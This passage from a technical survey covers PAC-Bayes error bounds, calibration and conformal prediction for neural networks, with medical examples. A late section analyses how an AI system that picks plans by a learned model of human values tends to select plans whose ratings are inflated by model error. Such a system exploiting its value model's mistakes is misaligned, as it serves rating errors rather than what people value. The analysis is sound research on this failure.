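Hayou and colleagues apply such a bound to random masks like those in their probabilistic fine-tuning. The user first chooses a distribution $P$ over networks, called the prior, and keeps back $m$ examples that play no part in this choice. Training then produces a second distribution $Q$, which may depend on all the data, including those $m$ examples. PAC-Bayes papers call $Q$ the posterior, though it need not be the Bayesian one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

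$$R(Q) \le \hat R(Q) + \min\Big\{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\varepsilon\big(\varepsilon + 2\hat R(Q)\big)},\; \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}\Big\}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \log(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{m}$$

- $R(Q)$ is the true average error, the chance that a network drawn from $Q$ misclassifies a new example.
- $\hat R(Q)$ is the average error of such networks on the $m$ evaluation examples.
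- $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how far training moved $Q$ from the prior.
- $\delta$ is the chance of drawing examples so unrepresentative that the limit fails. It is 0.05 for 95% confidence.

Here $P$ is only a reference point, whereas a Bayesian prior expresses a belief. *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (McAllester, 2013) stresses that the theory assumes no relationship between the prior and the process that generates the data. A bad prior makes the KL divergence large, which raises the bound, but the bound still holds.

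The bound is invalid if the prior depends on the evaluation examples. Suppose a network memorizes 30,000 random two-class labels, and someone then sets both $P$ and $Q$ to the same narrow distribution around its weights. The KL divergence and the error on those examples are both zero, so the formula bounds the error at 0.06%, while the true error is 50%.

The prior may depend on other data, and Hayou and colleagues typically train it on 40% to 80% of the training set. A user can also try several priors and keep the one with the lowest limit, as long as they add the log of the number tried to the KL divergence. This adds only 4.6 for 100 priors.

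### A worked example

If 20,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images determine the prior, 30,000 remain for evaluation. The table shows the limit at 95% confidence when the average error on those 30,000 images is 2%.

| KL divergence | $\varepsilon$ | Limit on the true average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.017 | 6.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.167 | 30.9% |
| 50,000 | 1.667 | 93.3% |

For a KL divergence of 500, the numerator of $\varepsilon$ is 500 + 8.8. The first expression in the minimum is then 0.048 and the second is 0.092, so the bound is 0.02 + 0.048 = 0.068. For a KL divergence of 50,000, the second expression is smaller, and the bound is 93.3%. A bound is called vacuous only if it is 100% or more, but this one is still useless because random guessing among ten classes is wrong only 90% of the time.

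Both expressions simplify a tighter bound that has no explicit formula (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025, *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*). The tighter bound treats the two error rates as the biases of two coins and requires the KL divergence from the first coin to the second to be at most $\varepsilon$. Solving this numerically lowers the 6.8% bound to 5.7% and the 93.3% bound to about 83%.

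### The divergence between two spike-and-slab distributions

Applying the theorem to random masks requires the KL divergence between two spike-and-slab distributions. For a single weight, let $Q$ be the distribution in which the weight is kept with probability $k$ and, if kept, drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $P$ have the same form, with parameters $k_0$, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(Q/P)$ over draws from $Q$.

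With probability $1-k$ the weight is exactly zero, and the ratio is $(1-k)/(1-k_0)$. Otherwise the weight comes from the Gaussian, which almost never produces an exact zero, so the two cases cannot be confused. The ratio is then $k/k_0$ times the ratio of the Gaussian densities. Averaging the logs gives

$$(1-k)\log\frac{1-k}{1-k_0} + k\log\frac{k}{k_0} + \frac{k}{2}\left[\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}\right]$$

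If all weights are independent under both distributions, the total is the sum over weights.

The formula in the main text of Hayou and colleagues' paper differs in two places. It divides the squared shift of the mean by $\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma_0^2$ and uses the ratio of standard deviations instead of the ratio of variances. These appear to be misprints, since the paper's appendix gives the correct version. The difference can be large. If the mean moves by 0.1 and the standard deviation shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05, the Gaussian part for a weight that is always present is 0.82 nats, but the main-text formula gives 2.10.

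The mask part becomes large when $Q$'s probability of keeping a weight is far from the prior's. If the prior keeps a weight with probability 0.0001 and $Q$ always keeps it, that weight adds at least 9.2 nats. A total of 500 nats would allow only 54 such weights, or 0.0005 nats per weight if spread evenly over a million weights. In practice, therefore, the prior has to contain most of the information in the network.

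### PAC-Bayes pruning

Hayou and colleagues' method, PAC-Bayes pruning, therefore trains the prior first. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary network on the part of the data reserved for the prior.
2. Set initial keep probabilities with a standard pruning score. Then train the keep probabilities, weights and noise levels on the same data to lower the average error of the randomly pruned networks. The result is the spike-and-slab prior $P$.
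3. Start $Q$ at the prior, and adjust its keep probabilities and mean weights to minimize the bound, using the remaining data for the error term.

The method keeps the mask random, whereas probabilistic fine-tuning settles on a fixed one. Training uses a smooth loss because the error rate has no useful gradient. This substitution is valid because the theorem holds for every $Q$, however it was found, and the final bound uses the actual error rate.

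On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, the limits were within a few percentage points of the test error of an ordinary pruned network across a wide range of sparsities. A prior trained on more data gave lower limits and lower errors. The third stage helped most on CIFAR-10 with 97.5% of the weights removed and 40% of the data used for the prior. In that setting, the error of $Q$ was 10% lower than the prior's, and the upper limit for $Q$ was below the prior's test error.

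Despite the method's name, these results provide limited evidence about random masks. Hayou and colleagues got their lowest bounds with keep probabilities close to 0 or 1, and they obtained the main results without training the keep probabilities in the third stage. The certified networks therefore probably had nearly identical masks and differed mainly in the Gaussian noise on their weights. On Fashion-MNIST, the bound rose as the masks became more random, probably because random masks increase the error of the sampled networks. The KL divergence is a less likely cause, because $P$ and $Q$ can share the same random masks without increasing it. Either way, minimizing the bound discourages the disagreement between masks that an epistemic score depends on.

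Sparse variational dropout cannot get a useful bound from its log-uniform prior. The theorem requires a prior that integrates to one, but the integral of this prior is infinite. Hayou and colleagues conclude that it can yield only vacuous bounds. Excluding extreme weights makes the prior proper, but the bound is still not useful. If $\log|w|$ may range from −10 to 10, even a weight that is pure noise adds about 1.6 nats to the KL divergence, ignoring the small part of its Gaussian outside the range. A million unneeded weights would add 1.6 million nats, and widening the range would increase this total without limit. Under a spike-and-slab prior, a weight that both the prior and the posterior always remove adds nothing.

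### From dropout to millions of weights

McAllester derived an early bound of this kind for dropout. His version removes each weight with probability $r$ and adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the survivors. The prior does the same around zero, so the mask terms cancel and the KL divergence for trained weights $m_i$ is

$$\frac{1-r}{2}\sum_i m_i^2$$

If the squared weights add up to 1,000, a dropout rate of 0.5 reduces the divergence from 500 to 250. The user must fix the rate before seeing the data, and a higher rate usually increases the error on the evaluation examples. Without the added noise, the divergence would be infinite, as it is for ordinary dropout.

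Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained error bounds below 100% for large networks by minimizing a PAC-Bayes bound directly. Researchers had long expected such bounds to exceed 100%. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. The prior was a Gaussian centred on the random starting weights, which don't depend on the data. The KL divergences were between 5,144 and 8,558, and the error bounds were between 16% and 22%. When they trained a network on random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound correctly became vacuous.

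The table compares their results with later ones. "Data-free" means that the prior used no training data, and the test error is for the certified predictor.

| Method | Task | Test error | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free prior, 2017 | MNIST, two classes | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Data-free prior, 2020 | MNIST | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| Learned prior, 2020 | MNIST | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Learned prior, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 14.8% | 16.7% |
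| Compression, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | – | 58.2% |
| Data-free prior, 2025 | CIFAR-10 | – | 73.8% |
| Held-out folds, 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The three results from 2020 come from *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, by Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues. Learning the prior from part of the data accounts for most of the improvement on MNIST. For the CIFAR-10 result, the paper used 70% of the images to learn the prior, whose mean network already had a test error of 14.9%. Training the random network to minimize the bound then barely changed this error.

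García-Pérez and colleagues argue that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, using a learned prior amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data, with extra mathematics. They are right about this network, because if the prior's mean network also made 14.9% errors on the other 15,000 images, a held-out test would give a limit of about 15.7%, below 16.7%. Hayou and colleagues' heavily pruned network is a counterexample, because the evaluation data improved its predictions.

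Their own data-free limit of 73.8% is for a small network of about 10,000 weights, and larger networks did worse or failed. They attribute this to the KL term, which grows with the number of weights even if the network effectively uses far fewer. They call the limit the first non-vacuous result for neural networks on CIFAR-10, but they overlook the learned priors of 2020 and the compression result of 2022.

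### Compression and the newest bounds

Compression bounds replace the random network with a short description of a fixed one. If rounding and compression reduce a network to $b$ bits, a prior that favours short descriptions can give it a probability of roughly $2^{-b}$. The KL divergence is then about $0.69\,b$, plus a little for encoding the length. Lotfi and colleagues used this method to obtain the 2022 result in the table and a limit of 11.6% on MNIST, according to *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

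The approach works best when the learned part of the model takes few bits to describe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They leave the original model fixed and learn only a small adjustment, which for one model with 8 billion weights can take as few as 80 bits. By their formula, this adds about 63 nats, far less than the 500 in the worked example. The original weights add nothing because they belong to the prior, but for the same reason the original model must not have learned from the evaluation examples. This is hard to verify for a model trained on much of the internet.

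Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. They can do this because the theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1. This bound is more relevant to uncertainty than a bound on the error rate, because the Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

Göring and colleagues limit the error on CIFAR-10 to 12.4% without using the KL divergence. They split the training data into five parts and train a network on each set of four. They then test each network's features on the part left out, using a simple classifier that copies the labels of the nearest training examples. To this they add limits on the disagreement between the classifier and the network, and between the network and one trained on all the data. The result applies to an ordinary fixed network.

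They also suggest why bounds based on random weights tend to be high. When they added a little noise to every weight of a trained network, its accuracy fell to 67%, but the nearest-neighbour classifier still reached 84% using the same noisy features. The last layer seems to be the part most sensitive to noise, and a PAC-Bayes bound for the whole network has to account for its errors.

### The plain held-out test

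A much simpler alternative to all these methods is to train a network, run it on $n$ examples that had no influence on it, and count the errors. Dziugaite and Roy give the corresponding bound, which has the same form as the tighter PAC-Bayes version but replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\log(2/\delta)/n$. The bound has no KL term because the network was fixed before anyone looked at the examples. It also holds for random networks if the user draws a new one for each example.

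An error rate of 2% on 30,000 held-out examples gives a limit of 2.2%. Matching the worked example's 6.8% takes 150 examples with three errors, and matching the tighter 5.7% takes about 220. Held-out limits are also much lower for real networks. Dziugaite and Roy's were around 3%, against 16% to 22% from PAC-Bayes. Göring and colleagues' network, with an error rate of 4.3% on 10,000 test images, would get a held-out limit of about 4.9% instead of 12.4%.

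The case for PAC-Bayes is strongest when labels are so scarce that holding out even a few hundred would harm training. Lamb and colleagues make this argument for safety data, and add that a held-out test gives little insight into why a model generalizes. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that, across more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST, runs with lower limits tended to have lower test errors, so they could use the limits to choose training settings without a separate validation set. For a clinic that can label a few hundred extra scans, however, the held-out test is simpler and usually gives a lower limit.

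### What the average leaves out

PAC-Bayes bounds for random networks limit the average error of a single random draw, but most methods in this field combine many draws. When a majority vote is wrong, at least half of the networks must be wrong, so the vote's error is at most twice the average error. The 6.8% guarantee therefore becomes 13.6% for the vote. In practice, a vote usually has a lower error than a single draw. In the data-free MNIST result from 2020, voting among 100 networks cut the test error from 5.1% to 2.6%. The factor of two does not apply to averaged probabilities, because a few very confident networks can outweigh a correct majority.

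The bounded error is also an average over inputs, so a network could misclassify every scan from a machine that supplies 5% of a clinic's images and still satisfy a limit of 6.8%. The 95% confidence refers to the draw of evaluation examples, so it does not mean that any particular diagnosis has a 95% chance of being right.

The guarantee no longer applies if the source of the data changes. Göring and colleagues say their method extends to such shifts, but it needs new labels to do so. With one set of pretrained features, they obtained an error limit of 23.1% on ImageNet. On a newer collection of similar photographs, a classifier rebuilt from the same features had an error of 37.5%. They used labelled images from that collection to obtain a valid limit of 43.0% for it. Lamb and colleagues likewise require a new calculation whenever the judged model or its prompts change.

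The bound also cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An error rate of 5% may come from ambiguous scans or from a poorly trained network, and the bound is the same in either case. The gap between the measured error and the bound shows only how far the true error could exceed the measured one. It shrinks with more data, as epistemic uncertainty does, but it does not measure that uncertainty. A network that is too simple for its task can have a small gap and a large error that a better model would remove.

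## Deciding how far to trust a single prediction

A PAC-Bayes bound gives every input the same limit, whereas the spread of the sampled predictions differs from one input to the next. Neither dropout nor variational inference ensures that a 95% error bar based on this spread will contain the true value 95% of the time.

### Credible intervals and coverage

The spread of the sampled networks' predictions leaves out observation noise. In the earlier one-weight model with 100 observations, the weight lies within about 0.2 of the posterior mean with 95% probability. The next observation also contains noise with a variance of 1, so it falls within that range only about 15% of the time. Adding a noise estimate helps if the estimate is good. Even then, the dropout rate may make the spread too wide or too narrow, and errors that all the sampled networks share do not widen it.

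Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift*, show how poor uncorrected intervals can be. Their networks estimate blood pressure from a pulse sensor, which shines light on the skin and records changes in blood volume. They scored each interval by its width plus a penalty for missing the true value. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance of the miss, so an interval 20 units wide that misses by 5 scores 220. Intervals of two standard deviations, calculated from 40% dropout in a network with no noise output, scored 403 for systolic pressure. When the researchers used held-out patients to correct the intervals' width, the score fell to about 80.

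A 95% Bayesian credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability, given the prior and the likelihood. Its coverage, which is how often such intervals contain the truth over many repetitions, can be very different. In the one-weight model with a single observation, the 95% credible interval is half the observation, plus or minus 1.39. These intervals contain the true weight more than 99% of the time if it is 0, but only 41% of the time if it is 3. Coverage is exactly 95% when averaged over true weights drawn from the prior.

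With 100 observations, coverage for a true weight of 3 rises to 94%, because the prior matters less. Users can't count on the same improvement in a neural network, because they mostly choose its prior for convenience and its approximate posterior can stay too narrow however much data there is.

The contraction theorem for spike-and-slab inference limits how far the distribution can be from the truth but does not fix its width, so it does not fill this gap. Suppose an estimate from $n$ observations has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A bell curve around the estimate with that standard deviation contracts to the truth at the same rate as one with a fifth of that standard deviation. Yet 95% intervals from the wider curve contain the truth 95% of the time, while those from the narrower curve contain it only 30% of the time. Bai and colleagues found in simulations that their spike-and-slab intervals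 had good coverage, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Four checks on held-out data

The first check is a calibration curve. The user groups predictions by their predicted probability and plots the share that were right in each group against the group's average predicted probability. If the network is well calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (Harris, Bench and colleagues, 2026) recommends drawing the curve for each class as well. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions at 70% confidence. If it is right for 75% of 900 healthy people and 25% of 100 patients, its overall accuracy is 70%, but 70% confidence is far too high for the patients. The guide reports a similar pattern in detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, where recalibrated probabilities were reliable overall but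 poor within classes.

For regression, the next check is interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. The user should also report the average interval width, since wide enough intervals contain every outcome. The guide's formula counts how often an interval contains the network's own prediction, which it almost always does. This appears to be a misprint for the true value.

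In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of 90% intervals from networks trained on small datasets. The table gives results for predicting concrete strength and the motion of a simulated robot arm, with 50 and 500 training examples.

| Method | Concrete, 50 | Concrete, 500 | Robot arm, 50 | Robot arm, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
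| Monte Carlo dropout | 52% | 59% | 41% | 85% |
| Bayes by Backprop | 40% | 55% | 25% | 72% |
| Deep ensemble | 49% | 39% | 42% | 69% |

All these intervals were too narrow, even though each network also produced its own noise estimate. More data usually improved coverage, but the ensemble's coverage on concrete got worse.

Intervals can have correct coverage even if the widest ones don't belong to the worst predictions. The third check therefore groups predictions by reported uncertainty and compares that uncertainty with each group's typical error. If the average reported standard deviation in a group is 8 and the root mean squared error is 12, the error is 50% larger than the model predicted. Harris and colleagues average these relative gaps into one number, but warn that for a well-calibrated model it grows with the square root of the number of groups. The numbers for two models are therefore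 comparable only if the user groups their predictions in the same way. Grouping by signal quality or another feature of the input can expose problems that grouping by uncertainty hides.

The last check is to repeat the others on shifted data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published the first large-scale evaluation of predictive uncertainty under such shifts. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary of that work, deep ensembles consistently did better than other methods as the shift increased.

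Moulaeifard and colleagues' newer results support this only in part. They trained their models on data from surgical patients and tested them on four outside datasets. In the hardest cases, ensembles usually gave the most accurate blood pressure estimates. But on recordings of mostly healthy volunteers, dropout was more accurate and gave the best intervals for systolic pressure.

Reported uncertainty also rose too little. The table covers a single network with a noise output and no dropout. It compares the network's average error with the average error its reported standard deviation would imply if errors followed a bell curve.

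| Test data | Reported standard deviation | Implied average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar source | 10.9 | 8.7 | 12.8 |
| Short recordings, patients with heart disease | 12.6 | 10.0 | 19.3 |

The network was already overconfident on the familiar source, and on the outside data its errors were nearly twice as large as it predicted. An ensemble responded better: its epistemic standard deviation rose from 4.0 to 10.7 millimetres of mercury on the outside data. Recalibration on the original source helped in most cases, but it made the intervals of some ensembles without a noise output much worse on the outside data.

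### How stable the rankings are

Instead of making these checks, a user might pick the method that won a published benchmark. Zhan and colleagues tested how far such a ranking holds with little data. For each dataset size, they trained six methods on 50 random subsets and scored the whole predicted distribution against the outcomes. They estimated the probability that dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble, accounting for the methods' shared subsets.

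| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht hulls | 0.13 | 0.01 | – | – |

The better method changed between datasets and sometimes between sizes of the same dataset. Even a probability of 1.00 that one method is better applies only to the average over many subsets, and a user normally has just one subset. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout would do better in only 72% of new experiments.

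These results may not hold for ensembles in general. The study's single networks predicted almost no noise, so their 90% intervals contained almost no outcomes on most datasets. An ensemble of such networks probably has the same fault, and dropout may have performed best partly because it prevented it. Still, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, also found no overall winner among eight methods on much larger medical datasets. The best choice depended on the task, the form of the uncertainty, the metric, and whether they measured reliability over everyone or within small groups. A method's small lead on someone else's data is therefore a poor reason to choose it.

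### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to turn any score into intervals, or sets of classes, with guaranteed average coverage. For a dropout network and a 90% target, it works as follows:

1. Train the network, then fix its weights, dropout rate and number of passes.
2. Take 999 labelled examples that had no influence on the first step.
3. Give each example a score, the absolute error of its prediction divided by its dropout spread.
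4. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (999+1) \times 0.9 \rceil = 900$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose this score is 2.3.
5. Multiply the spread of each new prediction by 2.3. A prediction with a spread of 0.4 gets an interval of ±0.92.

The guarantee requires the 999 examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The new example's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The interval contains the true value if the score is among the lowest 900, which has a 90% probability. The argument does not involve a prior, a posterior or the shape of the errors.

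The 90% coverage is an average over both new inputs and possible sets of held-out examples. For a given set of 999 held-out examples, long-run coverage usually lies between 88% and 92%. With 99, the range is roughly 83% to 95%. With fewer than nine, no finite interval can guarantee 90%.

Average coverage, like a PAC-Bayes bound, can look good even when results are poor on a machine that produces few of a clinic's scans. Holding out separate examples for each machine would make it possible to guarantee coverage for each one, but no finite dataset is enough to guarantee it for every possible image.

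A poor estimate of the spread makes the intervals the wrong size, but the coverage guarantee still holds. Suppose all errors follow the same bell curve with standard deviation 1, but the network reports a spread of 0.1 for half the inputs and 1 for the rest. The conformal multiplier for 90% coverage is then about 12.8. The first half get intervals of ±1.28, which cover 80% of outcomes, and the second half get ±12.8, which cover practically all of them. Coverage averages 90%, but giving every input ±1.64 would have been far better.

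For classification, a common score is one minus the probability that the network gives the true class. If the chosen score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. Harris and colleagues note that these sets are the smallest on average but tend to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

The guarantee appears to fail in one of Zhan and colleagues' results. Conformal intervals covered 90% of outcomes on the robot arm data with 500 training examples, but on the concrete data coverage fell from 93% with 50 examples to 59% with 500. Chance cannot explain this, since 59% is an average over 50 training subsets. A plausible cause is that the fixed test set differed from the rest of the data. Extra examples would then reduce errors on held-out data, which would narrow the intervals, but would not help much on the test set. Consistent with this,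 dropout's score on that test set barely improved between 100 and 500 examples.

Repeated measurements can break exchangeability in a way that is harder to notice. Moulaeifard and colleagues calibrated on 16,200 recordings from only 45 patients. Recordings from the same patient resemble each other, so the calibration set provides much less evidence about a new patient than 16,200 independent examples would.

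### Guarantees for pruned networks

Pruning does not affect conformal coverage, provided that the held-out calibration examples had no influence on which weights were removed. It is still unclear how much wider the prediction sets become. In *Uncertainty-aware neural network pruning*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham, Zhao (2026) reports that fully connected networks could lose 95% of their weights, and convolutional ones 80%, without compromising their uncertainty estimates. Zhao also developed a pruning rule that chooses weights by their effect on conformal uncertainty. Such a rule needs its own data, because reusing the final calibration examples would invalidate the coverage guarantee.

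*Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (Alvarez, 2024) instead guarantees a limit on the pruned network's average loss. The user chooses a tolerable error rate, such as 3%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, such as 5%. The procedure removes the 1% of weights smallest in magnitude, then the smallest 2%, and so on. At each level it calculates the probability of seeing so few errors on the held-out examples if the true error rate were 3%. It stops the first time this probability exceeds 5% and keeps the previous level. Stopping at the first failure avoids a correction for testing many levels, because the guarantee can be false only if the procedure wrongly accepts the first level whose true error rate exceeds 3%.

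With 9,000 held-out images of digits, these settings allow about 243 errors, or 2.7%, and Alvarez could remove 65% of the weights. Raising the tolerance to 5% let Alvarez remove 78% of them. The method can also run without labels by limiting how often the pruned network disagrees with the original, but the original's mistakes then remain.

Alvarez tested the procedure on a network with 13.8 million parameters that outlines growths in colonoscopy images. Even when Alvarez allowed the pruned network's outlines to differ from the original ones by an average of 10%, measured by their overlap, the procedure could remove only 10% of the weights. The guarantee covers only the average difference, so a user still needs another method to judge a single image.

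### Abstaining and deferring to a person

Alvarez's method also covers networks that can abstain when uncertain. It chooses a pruning level and a confidence threshold together, and the network answers only when its highest class probability exceeds the threshold. The guarantee limits the error rate among the answers the network gives. As pruning increased, the network abstained more often, which kept that error rate fairly stable. The user also has to report the abstention rate, because a network could meet almost any error target by answering only a few easy cases.

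Another rule is to accept a prediction if its conformal set contains one class, and send the case to a person if it contains more. But the coverage guarantee does not apply to the accepted cases alone. Suppose a test for a disease has 90% coverage, and 40% of its sets contain both "healthy" and "ill". Those sets always contain the right answer. If no set is empty, all the misses, 10% of the total, fall among the 60% of cases that are accepted, so one accepted answer in six is wrong. A clinic using this rule should measure the error rate on accepted cases, using held-out examples that it did not use to set the rule.

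Whether to defer on a measurement depends on the decision as well as the width of the interval. Harris and colleagues describe a clinician who gives a drug if a reading exceeds a limit. If the whole 95% interval lies above the limit, the clinician can treat with high confidence. If the interval crosses the limit, the clinician can repeat the measurement or use a more accurate device. A narrow interval that crosses the limit may therefore need more follow-up than a wide one far above it.

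Deferral also assumes that a human reader does better than the network on the deferred cases. These cases are hard for the network, and many may be hard for human readers too. Comparing the error rates of the network alone, the reader alone, and the two together shows whether deferral reduces errors.

### Error bars on a learned model of human values

Some AI alignment researchers are interested in models of human values, which take a description of a situation and predict how highly people would rate it. Error bars could show which predictions to distrust and which situations people should rate next. They could also be used to restrain a system that chooses its actions using the model.

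Choosing actions this way tends to select overestimates, a problem that medical screening does not have. Suppose a system compares 1,000 plans that all have a true value of 0, and the model's ratings have independent errors with standard deviation 1. The highest rating will average about 3.2. An interval of ±1.96 covers the truth for 95% of the plans, but almost never for the highest-rated one, because that is the plan with the largest positive error. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. The chosen plan is not exchangeable with ordinary examples, so the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to it.

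Wider intervals can cover the true value of every plan on a short, fixed list. For these 1,000 plans, intervals of ±4.1 would cover all the true values at once with 95% probability. Conformal prediction avoids the bell-curve assumption, but it would need at least 19,000 human ratings to give the same coverage. A system that can invent new plans has no fixed list, so these guarantees don't apply to it. Penalizing uncertain plans helps only until the search finds one with a high predicted rating, a large error and a small reported spread. An ensemble does not rule out such plans, because its members can all make the same mistake.

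Another option is to let the system choose plans, have people rate a random sample of its choices, and calibrate on those ratings. This restores exchangeability for further choices made in the same way, but a stronger search or a retrained model would require new ratings. The intervals would also cover only the ratings people would give. They would not account for doubt about whether those ratings, or the way the model learned from them, reflect human values.

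### A procedure for pulse-sensor models

Harris and colleagues wrote their guide for the makers and users of pulse-sensor devices, but most of it applies to other predictions. Their advice amounts to the following procedure:

1. Decide how people will use the prediction, and whether they need a variance, an interval or class probabilities.
2. Divide the data into training, validation, calibration and test sets. If the device will serve new patients, keep all of a patient's recordings in the same set.
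3. Choose a method that models both noise and uncertainty about the weights, such as a dropout network or ensemble with a noise output. Try several dropout rates or ensemble sizes.
4. Use the calibration set to rescale the uncertainty or to build conformal intervals.
5. On the test set, measure accuracy, coverage and width. Then compare errors with reported uncertainty within groups, for example by class or signal quality, and plot where the model is over- or underconfident.
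6. Keep the version with the best compromise between accuracy and reliability within groups.

The last step uses the test set to choose a winner, so the winner's results will look slightly too good. A maker should confirm them on new data, and Moulaeifard and colleagues' results are a strong reason to take those data from other hospitals and devices.

Following the procedure does not ensure a good result. For blood pressure in new patients, Harris and colleagues report that reliability within small groups was poor for every method, and that recalibration generally did not improve it. They also point out that a diagnosis often rests on one measurement, so the uncertainty estimate for that particular measurement needs to be reliable. No robust metric for this exists, because a single outcome cannot show whether 90% was the right probability. The nearest substitute is coverage among earlier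 patients who resemble the new one. If true coverage is 90%, the standard error of the measured coverage is 3 percentage points with 100 such patients and about 9 with only the ten most similar.
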